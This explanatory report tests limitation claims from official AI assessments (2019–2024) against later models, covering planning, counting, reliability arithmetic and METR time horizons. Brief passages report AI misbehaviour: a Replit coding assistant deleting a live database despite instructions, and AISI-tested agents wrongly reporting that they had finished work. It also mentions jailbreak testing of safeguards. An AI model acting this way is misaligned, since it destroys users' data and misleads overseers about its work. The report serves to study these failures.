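# Limitations named in official AI assessments from 2019 to 2024: which persisted and which did not

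## The official reports and how they described the limits of language models

An official assessment of AI is a report on what AI systems can do, published by a government body or commissioned by governments from a panel of experts. Several appeared between 2019 and 2024. The later ones list things that language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could not do or could not do reliably, such as carrying out a long piece of work or keeping false statements out of an answer. Each entry is a limitation claim, which is a dated statement that AI systems cannot do something or cannot do it reliably.

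The most detailed lists of limitations date from October 2023 and May 2024 and describe the models of the time, chiefly OpenAI's GPT-4 and its rivals from Anthropic and Google. Those models were several generations old by December 2026, so readers can check the lists against later models. If a limitation has since disappeared, that does not make the original report wrong, because it described the models available when it was written.

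### How language models work and how researchers test them

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable values (parameters) that a computer sets by trial and correction. Developers first train it to predict text. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024) gives a simple example where the model receives the first 500 words of a Wikipedia article and must predict word 501. Its predictions are random at first, but after each one the training program adjusts the parameters to make the correct word slightly more probable, and over an enormous body of text the predictions become good. Developers measure that text in tokens, the units a model reads and writes, which are usually words or parts of words. The largest training sets of 2023 held more than three trillion tokens. This stage, called pre-training,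 takes weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. It trains the model to produce likely continuations of a text, whether or not they are true.

Developers then fine-tune the model. They train it on examples of good answers or on pairs of better and worse ones, or they use reinforcement learning, in which they let the model attempt tasks and adjust it towards the attempts that score well. Thousands of contract workers may supply the feedback. After this stage, the model answers questions and follows instructions instead of only continuing the text it receives.

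A user types a request, called the prompt, and the model writes its reply one token at a time. It can use only the text that fits in its context window. Its parameters do not change during the conversation, so it does not learn a job from its users as a new employee would. The wording of the prompt affects the quality of the reply. For example, asking a model to think step by step noticeably improves its answers to mathematical and logical problems.

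A language model on its own only returns text. *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper the UK government published in October 2023, describes how researchers get a model to act by writing a program around it, called a scaffold. The scaffold prompts the model to make a plan and carry it out step by step, and connects it to tools such as a web browser. The model and scaffold together form an agent, a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal. AutoGPT was the best-known example in late 2023. An agent may fail because of the model or the scaffold, and a better scaffold can remove a limitation without any new training.

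Researchers compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The scores are a proxy for abilities, which researchers cannot observe directly and must infer from many observations of what a system does under particular conditions. Scores can depend as much on those conditions as on the model. GPT-4 at first scored about 42.5% on MATH, a benchmark of mathematical problems, but later work that still used GPT-4 reached 84.3%, close to the score of expert human testers.

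Scores can also overstate a model's ability. If the training data included the test questions or their answers, which researchers call contamination, a model may recall a solution it could not have worked out. The human scores used for comparison are sometimes based on little evidence as well. The one for ImageNet, a famous image recognition benchmark, is based on the labels of a single graduate student.

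### Who wrote the reports

The earliest official texts contain little about language models. *A definition of AI* (2018), which the High-Level Expert Group on AI wrote for the European Commission just before the period covered here, explains AI through the example of a cleaning system that has to decide whether a floor is dirty. It mentions in passing that AI could not yet rely on common sense, but it does not discuss language models and so makes no testable claim about them.

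A 2019 defence act established the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI). According to Defense One's *US Unprepared for AI Competition with China, Commission Finds* (2021), its members approved their final report after two years of work, with the aim of making the armed forces and intelligence agencies "AI-ready" by 2025. The report's introductory chapter, *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, mentions language models as a success, saying that few people five years earlier would have predicted systems whose text reads almost like human prose. The commissioners listed weaknesses of AI or machine learning in general. They wrote that such systems absorb the biases of their training data, are hard to interpret, handle only narrow tasks and need large amounts of labelled data, and that even the most capable lacked common sense.

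*Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021), a university report, includes a list that deals with language models by name, which no official assessment from that year does. It is the second report of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), an endowed project that convenes a new panel every five years. It is not strictly an official assessment, because no government commissioned it, though governments are among its intended readers. According to AI100, a standing committee set the questions, and 17 experts led by Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, answered them.

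The panel was familiar with GPT-3, a direct ancestor of the models behind ChatGPT. It judged that language models showed no deep understanding of the texts they processed. The models beat people on question-answering benchmarks by exploiting accidental patterns in the test questions, but they did far worse on questions that arise naturally. The panel also named bias and the shortage of good data for smaller languages as limitations. Elsewhere in the report, it listed independent mathematical discovery as an open challenge for AI as a whole.

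AI100 also explains why the American commission's list of four weaknesses of machine learning fits language models poorly. A model that learns to fill in missing words doesn't need people to label its data, because the text itself contains the right answer. The need for labeled data, one of the four weaknesses, therefore did not apply to language models even in 2021, and it would be a mistake to read the other three as findings about them.

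Two years later, after ChatGPT had brought the subject to the attention of heads of government, the UK government hosted an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and wrote its discussion paper to support it. The paper reviews published research. Eight outside experts commented on it, but neither they nor the government necessarily endorse its conclusions. It lists many abilities and also names limitations: hallucination (false or invented statements that a model presents as fact), loss of coherence over long tasks, and lack of knowledge about the particular company or project in which a task arises. Unusually, it suggests possible remedies for each, such as giving a model access to a store of reliable knowledge.

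For the companion paper, *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), the UK Government Office for Science consulted more than 50 experts between April and September 2023 and did desk research. The office assessed current systems under ten headings, including content creation, memory and robotics, and for most headings described both an ability and its limits. It also recorded disagreements, such as over when artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people at most mental work) would arrive. The experts' estimates ranged from 2025 to never, and the office warned that many of those who expected it soon had a commercial interest in saying so.

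In May 2024 a government body published test results of its own. AISI, the UK's AI Safety Institute (since February 2025 the AI Security Institute), examined five models that were already in public use and identified them only by colours. It tested four things:

- **Cyber security.** The models attempted puzzles in which the solver has to find a hidden string of text. The institute took 83 from a competition for high-school students and 12 from one for university students, and its experts wrote ten more that they kept private to guard against contamination.
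- **Chemistry and biology.** The models answered more than 600 private questions, and the institute compared the answers with those of people who had doctorates or relevant work experience.
- **Agent tasks.** The institute sorted digital tasks, mostly in software engineering, by the time a skilled engineer would need. Short-horizon tasks took less than an hour. Long-horizon tasks could take more than four hours and as many as 20.
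- **Safeguards.** Staff tried to obtain harmful answers with simple tricks, known as jailbreaks, that get round a model's training to refuse.

The interim *International Scientific Report* appeared in the same month. The countries at Bletchley Park had agreed to support it, and Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chaired it. Seventy-five experts contributed, including an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations. The UK government published it and supplied the secretariat, but the independent writers had full control of the content. They had six months and covered only general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do a wide variety of tasks. They often paired an ability with a related weakness, such as creativity with hallucination, or skill in formal reasoning with difficulty in combining many steps.

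In 2024, the House of Lords also reported on large language models, and the US standards agency NIST published a profile of generative AI. Neither is among the four core documents.

### What the claims rest on

A claim about a limitation is easiest to check years later if it rests on test results. When AISI reported that no model had completed a long-horizon task, it also described the tasks, the tools and the number of attempts, so a later tester can set a newer model similar work. The result still depends on the test conditions. Only two of the five models attempted the long tasks, with a limit of ten million tokens per attempt. The institute's scaffold scored 25% on GAIA, a public benchmark for AI assistants, while the best scaffold of the time scored 32%, so a stronger set-up might have got further with the same models. AISI also identified the models only by colour, which makes it hard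 for outsiders to repeat the tests on the models that failed.

A literature review covers far more ground, but its claims depend on when and how the underlying studies were done. For example, one of the discussion paper's main illustrations of general reasoning comes from PaLM, a Google model from 2022. Bengio's writing group expected its sources to explain their methods clearly and treat objections fairly, among other standards, but it did not insist on peer review because the field was moving too quickly. A reader who wants to know exactly which model failed at which task usually has to go back to the original study.

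Statements of expert consensus are the hardest to check. A summary box in the interim report lists tasks that most experts thought general-purpose AI could not yet do: useful robotic work such as household tasks, reliably avoiding false statements, and developing entirely novel complex ideas. The box contains no references, and words like "useful" and "entirely novel" leave room for argument about what would refute the claims. The list still carries some weight because the writers acknowledged their disagreements on other questions, including whether progress would slow down or speed up.

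Agreement between the documents is weaker evidence than agreement between independent reports would be, because some of the same people contributed to them. Bengio was one of the eight experts who commented on the UK government's discussion paper, and seven months later he chaired the interim report. Three more of the eight, Arvind Narayanan, Paul Christiano and John McDermid, became senior advisers to it. Hiroaki Kitano of Sony sat on the AI100 panel in 2021 and on the international advisory panel in 2024. The AI Safety Institute hosted the interim report's secretariat while it was running its own tests. The introductions to the discussion paper and the interim report begin with the same sentence. When both documents name hallucination as a limitation, that is closer to one well-informed judgement repeated than to two separate findings. The institute's tests are an exception because they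 produced new data.

### The kinds of limitation

The table groups the limitations by subject and shows which documents name them in their main lists, summaries or test results. A dash means the limitation does not appear in those parts. "AI in general" marks a statement the AI100 panel made about the whole field rather than about language models.

| Kind of limitation | AI100, 2021 | UK government discussion paper, 2023 | UK government Annex A, 2023 | AISI tests, 2024 | UK government interim international report, 2024 |
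|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and long tasks | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Context, memory and local knowledge | – | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| False statements and invented sources | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mathematics and new ideas | AI in general | – | Yes | – | Yes |
| Shallow understanding, failure on simple or reworded questions | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| Harder cyber security tasks | – | – | – | Yes | Yes |
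| Robots and physical tasks | AI in general | – | Yes | – | Yes |
| Bias, opacity or weak safeguards | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |

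## How to turn a stated limitation into a verdict

The official reports, written for ministers and officials, rarely specified what would show that a limitation had disappeared. Experts at the time also disagreed about how to measure progress, which the UK government listed in Annex A as a barrier to monitoring AI. Comparing the reports' statements with the models of late 2026 therefore requires a fixed procedure, so that a reader who disputes a verdict can see which step produced it.

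### The procedure

1. Copy the exact wording and the date. If a document makes the same point twice in different words, copy both versions.
2. Split compound statements. The UK government's Annex A describes models that "produce regular errors and cannot check their own work". Those are two claims, and one could fall without the other.
3. Mark the word that carries the claim, such as "cannot", "struggle", "regularly" or "reliably". It determines how much success would overturn the statement.
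4. Find the test that the report cited, and note any remedy it proposed. If it cited no test, look for the nearest evidence from the same period.
5. Fix a threshold before looking at later results.
6. Choose the evidence, applying the same rules to every claim about which models, tools and kinds of result count.
7. Give the verdict and two dates: when a result first met the threshold, and when the scorer last checked.

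Step 5 is hard to follow honestly because anyone scoring these claims in 2026 already knows roughly how models have improved. Basing the threshold on the report's own test helps. For example, the AI Safety Institute found in 2024 that no model completed a long-horizon task, so the threshold is completing tasks of that length. Where a report cited no test, the marked word determines the default threshold.

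| Wording | Example | Where it appears | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cannot", "not capable of" | Models "cannot check their own work" | UK government, Annex A | Leading models succeed repeatedly at tasks of that kind |
| "often", "regularly", "struggle" | The agent AutoGPT "frequently gets stuck on a loop" | UK government, Annex A | Leading models or agents fail in fewer than about one attempt in ten |
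| "not reliably" | AI is not capable of "reliably avoiding false statements" | UK government, interim report | They fail no more often than a competent person doing the same work, including on repeated attempts |
| "can fail" | Models "can fail at very simple problems" | UK government, Annex A | Nothing, unless the scorer adds a failure rate |

The one-in-ten figure is a convention, and another scorer could defend one in twenty. The statement in the last row, that models can fail at simple problems, stays true as long as anyone can find a single failure, so even great progress might not refute it. The version to score is the stronger one elsewhere in the same document, that models "often fail at simple problems".

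Some sentences that look like claims about AI's limitations describe the state of research. The UK government wrote in Annex A that there was no strong evidence that models had a reliable theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe. A better experiment on the same models could have supplied that evidence.

### The four verdicts

- Gone: leading public models with ordinary tools pass a test at least as hard as the one the report relied on, and real use agrees.
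- Narrowed: part of the claim has fallen, or the claim now holds only under conditions that the scorer can state.
- Persists: the failure still occurs at a rate that matters for the use the report had in mind.
- Cannot be scored: no observable result would settle the claim.

"Ordinary tools" are those that come with a public product, such as web search and code execution. "Gone" requires two kinds of evidence, so a high benchmark score alone supports at most "narrowed". Whether a limitation "persists" depends on how the system is used as well as how often it fails. An error rate of one in twenty may be harmless in a first draft that somebody will edit but unacceptable in a payment system.

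### Which models, tools and results count

The reports described the strongest models of their day. In Annex A, the UK government defined its subject as models that match or exceed the most advanced ones then available, so it makes sense to check the stated limitations against the strongest models of 2026. Unreleased models do not count, because outsiders cannot check them. There is also a case for scoring typical models, because many people use smaller, cheaper ones, which can perform much worse. *The Position Curse* (2026), a study of how well models navigate lists, first asked models how many items a list contained. The two-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 answered correctly 78% of the time, and the nine-billion-parameter version was always right. Where smaller models lag that far behind, the verdict should name the models it applies to.

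Tools can change a result completely. In *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, Sato (2026) proposed the zero-error horizon, the largest problem size up to which a model makes no mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 correctly multiplied every pair of whole numbers up to 126, then got 127 × 82 wrong. With a calculator, the horizon could be unlimited. Sato left the calculator out to study the model itself, and noted that a model with a calculator may not use it for an easy sum, or may mishandle the result. Those are good reasons for a researcher to test without tools. A minister who reads that AI cannot do something is more likely to care about the product people use, so this report counts results achieved with ordinary tools. A scaffold that researchers build for one benchmark is not an ordinary tool, and success that depends on it supports only "narrowed".

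Benchmarks give dated results that others can repeat, but their tasks are tidier than real work. Incidents from real use show what happens outside the laboratory, though seldom how often. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions a Replit coding assistant that deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and a New York City chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice. These cases prove that such failures occur, but to establish a rate, someone also has to count the times nothing went wrong, as audits and field experiments do. A few incidents are therefore weak support for a verdict of "persists", unless a single failure would do serious harm.

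### Average success and success every time

Most benchmarks report average success, but a claim that a system does something "reliably" is about success every time. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) illustrates the difference with an agent that rebooks flights and succeeds 70% of the time. The chance that it succeeds at least once in three attempts, called pass@3, is 1 − 0.3³, or about 97%. The chance that it succeeds all three times, called pass^3, is 0.7³, or 34.3%. A result like pass@3 can overturn a claim that a system cannot do a task, but only a result like pass^3 bears on a claim that it cannot do the task reliably.

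The same arithmetic applies within a single job. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model copies the total from an invoice correctly 95% of the time, and that a clerk gives it ten invoices. If the errors are independent, meaning that a mistake on one invoice makes a mistake on the next neither more nor less likely, the chance that all ten totals are right is:

0.95 × 0.95 × ... × 0.95 (ten times) = 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

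So four batches in ten contain at least one mistake, even though the model would score 95% on a benchmark of single invoices. To get 95% of the batches entirely right, the model would need to succeed on about 99.5% of invoices. The table gives the chance of a perfect run for other lengths and success rates.

| Success per item | 10 items | 50 items | 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% | 0.003% |
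| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

Small gains near the top of the scale therefore matter a lot for long jobs. Going from 99% to 99.9% raises the chance of a perfect run of 100 items from 37% to 90%, even though the gain looks trivial on a benchmark.

The table is only a starting point, because real errors are rarely independent and often cluster on particular tasks. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on multi-stage analytical work, ran each agent three times on the same tasks. On one group of tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had identical pass@3 and pass^3 scores, so it solved each task either every time or never. Multiplying its average score by itself would have made it look less consistent than it was. On another group, 11 of the 13 agents solved no task all three times.

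Mistakes can also lead to further mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models became less accurate after making errors, and that larger models were no better at avoiding this. Qwen3 models that reason in writing before they answer did avoid it, and their accuracy at the hundredth turn held steady regardless of the earlier error rate. Mistakes caused by earlier mistakes make bad runs worse, but they don't lower the chance of a perfect run, which has no earlier mistakes. If the 95% in the invoice example is an average that includes invoices handled after a mistake, the model is more than 95% accurate before its first mistake. Other things being equal, its chance of getting all ten right is then higher than 60%.

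An agent could in principle notice a mistake and repair it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. No agent's response undid the error in any of the 95 runs. The study covered only failed runs, so its figures do not show how often agents repair mistakes in runs that succeed.

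The reliability an agent needs depends on who checks its output. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable if it works unattended. They gave 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five attempts at each task in two benchmarks. They also reworded the instructions and asked the models how confident they were. Accuracy rose much faster than an overall reliability score built from consistency, robustness and the quality of the confidence estimates. They acknowledge that the score's weights are a matter of judgement, but the low consistency between attempts doesn't depend on those weights. A scorer who looks only at averages will therefore mark reliability limitations "gone" too early. Time horizons, a common measure of the length of task an agent can complete, usually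 assume a 50% success rate, so they are better suited to testing a claim that a model "cannot" do something than a claim that it does "not reliably" do it.

### How scoring goes wrong

Contamination inflates scores, which leads to false verdicts of "gone". The usual check is to compare a model's results on public questions with its results on private or newly written ones. Models can also gain an advantage from familiarity with a test's format, without seeing any answers. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) found that models trained after the release of ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract grid puzzles, scored higher than those trained before it. Familiarity with the format may be part of the reason, but Dai and Fan acknowledge that comparing release dates cannot separate it from other improvements.

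A benchmark is saturated when leading models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. Sato shows that the choice of range can hide a difference between models. On multiplication with numbers up to 20 or even 50, a Qwen2.5 model with seven billion parameters looks almost as good as one with 72 billion. With numbers up to 99, the smaller model scores 93.2% and the larger one 98.6%, and their zero-error horizons are 22 and 42. When several models score just below the maximum, a scorer should look for a harder version of the test before marking the limitation "gone".

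The last few errors on a saturated test may also be caused by faults in the test. In τ-bench, a customer service simulation, other researchers had found faults in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including wrong answers in the key. Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26, and accuracy was significantly higher than on the full set. A low score on the full set could have led to a wrong verdict of "persists".

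Poor elicitation also produces false "persists" verdicts. Elicitation means drawing out what a model can do through good prompts, tools and enough attempts. GPT-4's score on the MATH benchmark roughly doubled with better elicitation. Small changes also matter. Sato measured the zero-error horizon of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model using five ways of asking the model to multiply, and the results ranged from 26 to 43.

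Reading the records of failed attempts is the best protection against misjudging why a system failed. Wang and colleagues searched a public collection of failed agent runs and found that in 26 of the 58 runs by one hand-built system, the model provider's content filter had shut down the coordinating agent. The surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written, so anyone who saw only those answers would have blamed the agents' reasoning.

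When a stated limitation no longer holds, a broader claim sometimes replaces it. According to Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, later models fixed most of the flaws that the critic Gary Marcus had listed in earlier GPT models. Marcus replied that correct answers had become more likely, at least between GPT-2 and GPT-3, but that an "underlying problem" remained. He may be right, and may have meant this from the start, but it is a different claim from "the model gets this question wrong" and needs a different test. The exact wording copied in step 1 makes the change easy to spot. The scorer gives the original sentence its verdict and enters the broader claim separately, with its own date.

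Treating a description as a forecast is misleading. The UK government's interim report calls itself a snapshot, so its list of tasks that AI could not yet do is not a set of predictions. Forecasts in these documents usually come with a condition or a future date. For instance, the same report estimates that, if trends continue, some models will be trained by the end of 2026 with 40 to 100 times the computing power used for the largest models published in 2023.

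### A worked example: GPT-2

In the introduction to the UK government's interim report of May 2024, Bengio's writing group wrote that GPT-2, the most advanced language model of 2019, "could not always count to ten" and "could not reliably produce a coherent paragraph". The executive summary makes the stronger claim that the leading models of five years earlier "could rarely produce" such a paragraph. The report therefore makes one claim about counting and two claims of different strength about paragraphs. A model that produces a coherent paragraph half the time fits "not reliably" but not "rarely".

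The writers cited no test for either claim. The counting claim had appeared earlier in *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), which said, also without a source, that GPT-2 "could not reliably count to ten". Several people worked on both documents, including Bengio and Sören Mindermann, the interim report's scientific coordinator, so the repetition adds no independent support.

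The nearest evidence from the time is OpenAI's own announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019). It says GPT-2 "generates coherent paragraphs of text", but adds that a good sample took a few tries. The text was reasonable about half the time on familiar topics such as Brexit, and could be poor on technical subjects. Faults included repetition, abrupt changes of topic and descriptions of fires burning under water. OpenAI picked the published samples by hand, so they probably make the model look better than it was, and the 50% figure is a rough estimate. Even so, "not reliably" is a fair description, but "rarely" is too strong for familiar topics.

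A suitable threshold for the claim about paragraphs is that leading models write a coherent paragraph at the first attempt about as often as a competent writer does, on both familiar and technical topics. According to the UK government's interim report, most experts agreed by May 2024 that general-purpose AI could hold a fluent conversation over several turns, which would be hard for a model that could not write coherent paragraphs. The verdict is therefore that the limitation was "gone" by May 2024 at the latest. This rests on expert agreement and everyday use instead of a benchmark, which is enough for such an undemanding task. Like the executive summary, the verdict applies to leading models and not to GPT-2 itself, which has not improved.

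The counting claim is harder to score because "count to ten" could mean reciting the numbers or counting ten things. Later researchers have tested the second, more demanding reading. In *The Position Curse*, accuracy stayed between 94% and 100% for lists of up to 20 items. Dai and Fan tested 205 models without tools on strings of identical items and measured the length up to which each model gave the exact number more often than not. The median was 50 and the best result was 627. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 317, with a few isolated errors at shorter lengths. A claim that leading models usually fail to count ten items would no longer hold.

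The writers' word "always", however, sets a higher bar. Dai and Fan normally tried each length once per scan, so a correct answer at ten does not show that the model would be right every time. Format also matters, as one leading model could count the letter "a" up to 89 when commas separated the letters, but only up to 19 when section signs did. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) found that seven chat models often gave the wrong length for a list of words in plain view. Sato tested parity, which is weaker evidence than the paper's title suggests. GPT-5.2, answering immediately and without tools, gave the wrong answer when asked whether the string 11000 contains an odd or an even number of ones.

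A model that can run code could count the items with a one-line program. None of these studies measured how often models would do so, and a model might skip the tool for such an easy question. As of December 2026, the verdict on "could not always count to ten" is "narrowed", because leading models can count ten items but the tests do not establish that they do so every time and in every format. None of these studies tested whether models can recite the numbers from one to ten, so a scorer who read the phrase that way would need to run a new test.

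## Planning and long tasks

Planning covers two abilities that need separate scores: working out a short series of steps to reach a goal, and keeping a task on course for many hours. Official assessments from 2023 and 2024 found language models weak at both. The table lists their four claims, the evidence for each, and any suggested remedy.

| Claim | Source | Evidence | Remedy suggested |
|---|---|---|---|
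| Models are "less reliable on tasks that require long-term planning" or many sequential steps, such as writing a novel | UK government, discussion paper, October 2023 | A 2023 test of four agents | Long-term memory, more training data on long tasks, better scaffolds, splitting tasks into steps |
| Models "display limited ability to set out logical and executable plans", and plan worse when key variables have random names | UK government, Annex A, October 2023 | Published studies | New architectures, training and fine-tuning |
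| Agents "often get stuck in loops and cannot self-correct" | UK government, discussion paper; similar wording in Annex A | Users' reports about AutoGPT (Annex A) | Better scaffolds |
| No tested model completed a long-horizon task | AISI, May 2024 | Its own tests | None |

The first claim, that AI systems fail more often at long tasks than at short ones, may always be true, because the same is true of people. But the length at which failures become common can change. The UK government's evidence for the claim came from tasks that are short for a person, not from writing novels. It cited a test by ARC Evals, the evaluation group now called METR, of four agents built on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. The agents were inconsistent at listing the top ten BBC news articles, and they failed to identify a company's recent hires.

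For short plans, the threshold is that leading models produce a correct plan in at least nine out of ten attempts. For long tasks like those AISI set, which take a skilled person more than four hours, leading agents must succeed about half the time, so that one lucky run is not enough to meet the threshold.

### Short plans and disguised names

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues, 2023) tested models on problems from Blocksworld, a puzzle in which a robot hand moves one block at a time. If block C sits on block A, block B stands beside them, and the goal is to put A on B, the plan has four steps: lift C off A, put C on the table, pick up A, and stack A on B. A program can check every step against the rules, so no person has to judge the plan.

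The benchmark also includes a disguised version, Mystery Blocksworld. The rules are the same, but the actions have misleading names, such as "attack" for "pick up" and "succumb" for "put down". A conventional planning program does equally well on both versions because it uses only the rules. A model that relies on having read about stacking blocks should do much worse on the disguised one. The UK government described this drop in Annex A and added that it may support the idea that models plan by matching patterns in their training data.

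GPT-4's results fitted that idea. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) reported that GPT-4 solved about 35% of 600 ordinary Blocksworld problems and almost none of the disguised ones. They then tested o1-preview, a model that OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning to reason in writing before answering and released in September 2024. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones, but about 24% of larger problems that needed 20 to 40 steps.

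A year later, *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on harder problems from an international planning competition. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved about as many as LAMA, an established planning program. When the researchers disguised the names in the problems, every language model did worse, though the drop was smaller than in earlier studies.

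*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati et al., 2024) argues that a language model cannot plan or check plans by itself. According to the paper, the model retrieves something close to plans it has seen, so it needs a separate program to verify its output. If models only retrieved plans, disguising the words in a problem should reduce any model's score to almost nothing. GPT-4's score did fall that far, but o1-preview solved half of the disguised problems without an outside checker. The gap between o1-preview's scores on the ordinary and disguised problems shows that familiar wording still helped it a great deal.

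Classing models like o1 as a different kind of system does not make the official claim correct, because the claim was about the most advanced models available and o1-preview is still a language model with further training. The 2024 paper's title does separate "LRMs" (large reasoning models) from "LLMs", and that distinction may be useful for explaining how the models work.

Even the narrower argument about models that answer without written reasoning has weakened. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, a blog post, describes tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with that reasoning switched off. It reports much higher performance than before on tasks that need several steps of thought, including all the puzzles in its test set.

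In Annex A, the UK government also forecast that systems with better planning and memory would arrive before 2024. If o1-preview marks the improvement in planning, that part of the forecast was about nine months too early.

### The May 2024 tests of agents

AISI tested whether models could carry out digital work without supervision. It gave them a simple scaffold with a Python interpreter, a command line and tools for editing files. The short tasks (under an hour) included fixing a fault on a Linux machine and setting up a web server. The long tasks (up to 20 hours) included building a web app and improving the software around an agent. Most tasks came from the public GAIA benchmark or from METR, but AISI wrote one short task and one long task itself.

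Agents could use 300,000 tokens in each attempt at a short task, far fewer than in a long one. AISI ran every version of a short task ten times and every version of a long task five times. The results were:

| Model | Short-horizon tasks completed | Long-horizon tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Purple and Blue | 20–40% | None |
| Green | Less than 10% | Not tested |

Some models reached the first milestones of a long task. AISI read the records of failed attempts and found that on short tasks, the models often made small errors, such as syntax mistakes in their code. On long tasks, they made good initial plans but did not test their solutions enough, or failed to correct early mistakes. Sometimes they invented constraints or wrongly reported finishing part of the work.

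AISI wrote in its summary that the models could not "plan and execute" more complex tasks, but its analysis of the failures suggests that the problem was mainly execution. A model that plans well but does not routinely test its work will fail a 12-hour task, and a better plan would not help much.

### How METR measures the length of task an agent can do

AISI took most of its long tasks from METR, so METR's later work is the closest thing to a repeat of the test. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how to reduce an agent's results to one number, its time horizon:

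1. Collect tasks with clear instructions and results that a program can check. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cyber security.
2. Pay skilled people to do them, and record how long they take. METR uses the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that one very slow attempt distorts less. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
3. Let the agent try each task six times, then check the runs for cheating.
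4. Fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that gives the agent's chance of success for each length of task. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* notes, the fit uses the logarithm of the human time, so going from one hour to two counts as much as going from four to eight.
5. Find the length at which the curve crosses 50%. That is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

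The curve can be written as:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50% horizon (the value of t at which the chance of success is one half), and b sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

Two published horizons are enough to find b. METR's first estimate of GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, or 137 minutes. The 80% horizon was 25 minutes, as tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reported at the time. Putting the second figure into the formula gives:

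0.8 = 1 / (1 + (25 / 137)ᵇ)

(25 / 137)ᵇ = 0.25

b = ln 0.25 / ln (25 / 137) ≈ 0.815

For a task that takes a person four hours, or 240 minutes, the curve then predicts:

p(240) = 1 / (1 + (240 / 137)^0.815) ≈ 0.39

On this curve, GPT-5 should succeed on about 39% of four-hour tasks, 26% of eight-hour tasks and 15% of 20-hour tasks. Each time the task length doubles, the odds of failure (the chance of failing divided by the chance of succeeding) rise by a factor of about 1.76.

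The 39% chance does not apply equally to every four-hour task. METR found that on tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The prediction also depends on the set of tasks. METR later used a larger set and raised its estimate of GPT-5's 50% horizon to 214 minutes. If b stayed the same, the predicted chance on a four-hour task would be about 48%.

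A time horizon describes how difficult a task is, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An eight-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can replace a worker for a day, because METR's human testers start each task without prior context, like new hires, and most real jobs involve other people and results that a program cannot score. A thousand separate one-hour problems do not count as a 1,000-hour task, because they could be divided among many workers.

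### From three minutes to a working week

METR revised its estimates in January 2026 using a set of 228 tasks, and the first five rows of the table come from that revision. The last row is an estimate for a later model from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) by Cotra, who works at METR.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
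| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 74–201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

The estimate for GPT-4 agrees with what AISI found. If GPT-4's curve were as steep as GPT-5's, its chance of completing a four-hour task would be about 3%, so a handful of attempts would probably all fail.

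In December 2025, METR published its central estimate of Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon, the first above four hours for any model. The confidence interval starts at 2.8 hours, so the true horizon could have been shorter than four. The whole interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, lies above four hours, so February is the safer date for the threshold. Cotra had predicted in January that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought that forecast was much too conservative.

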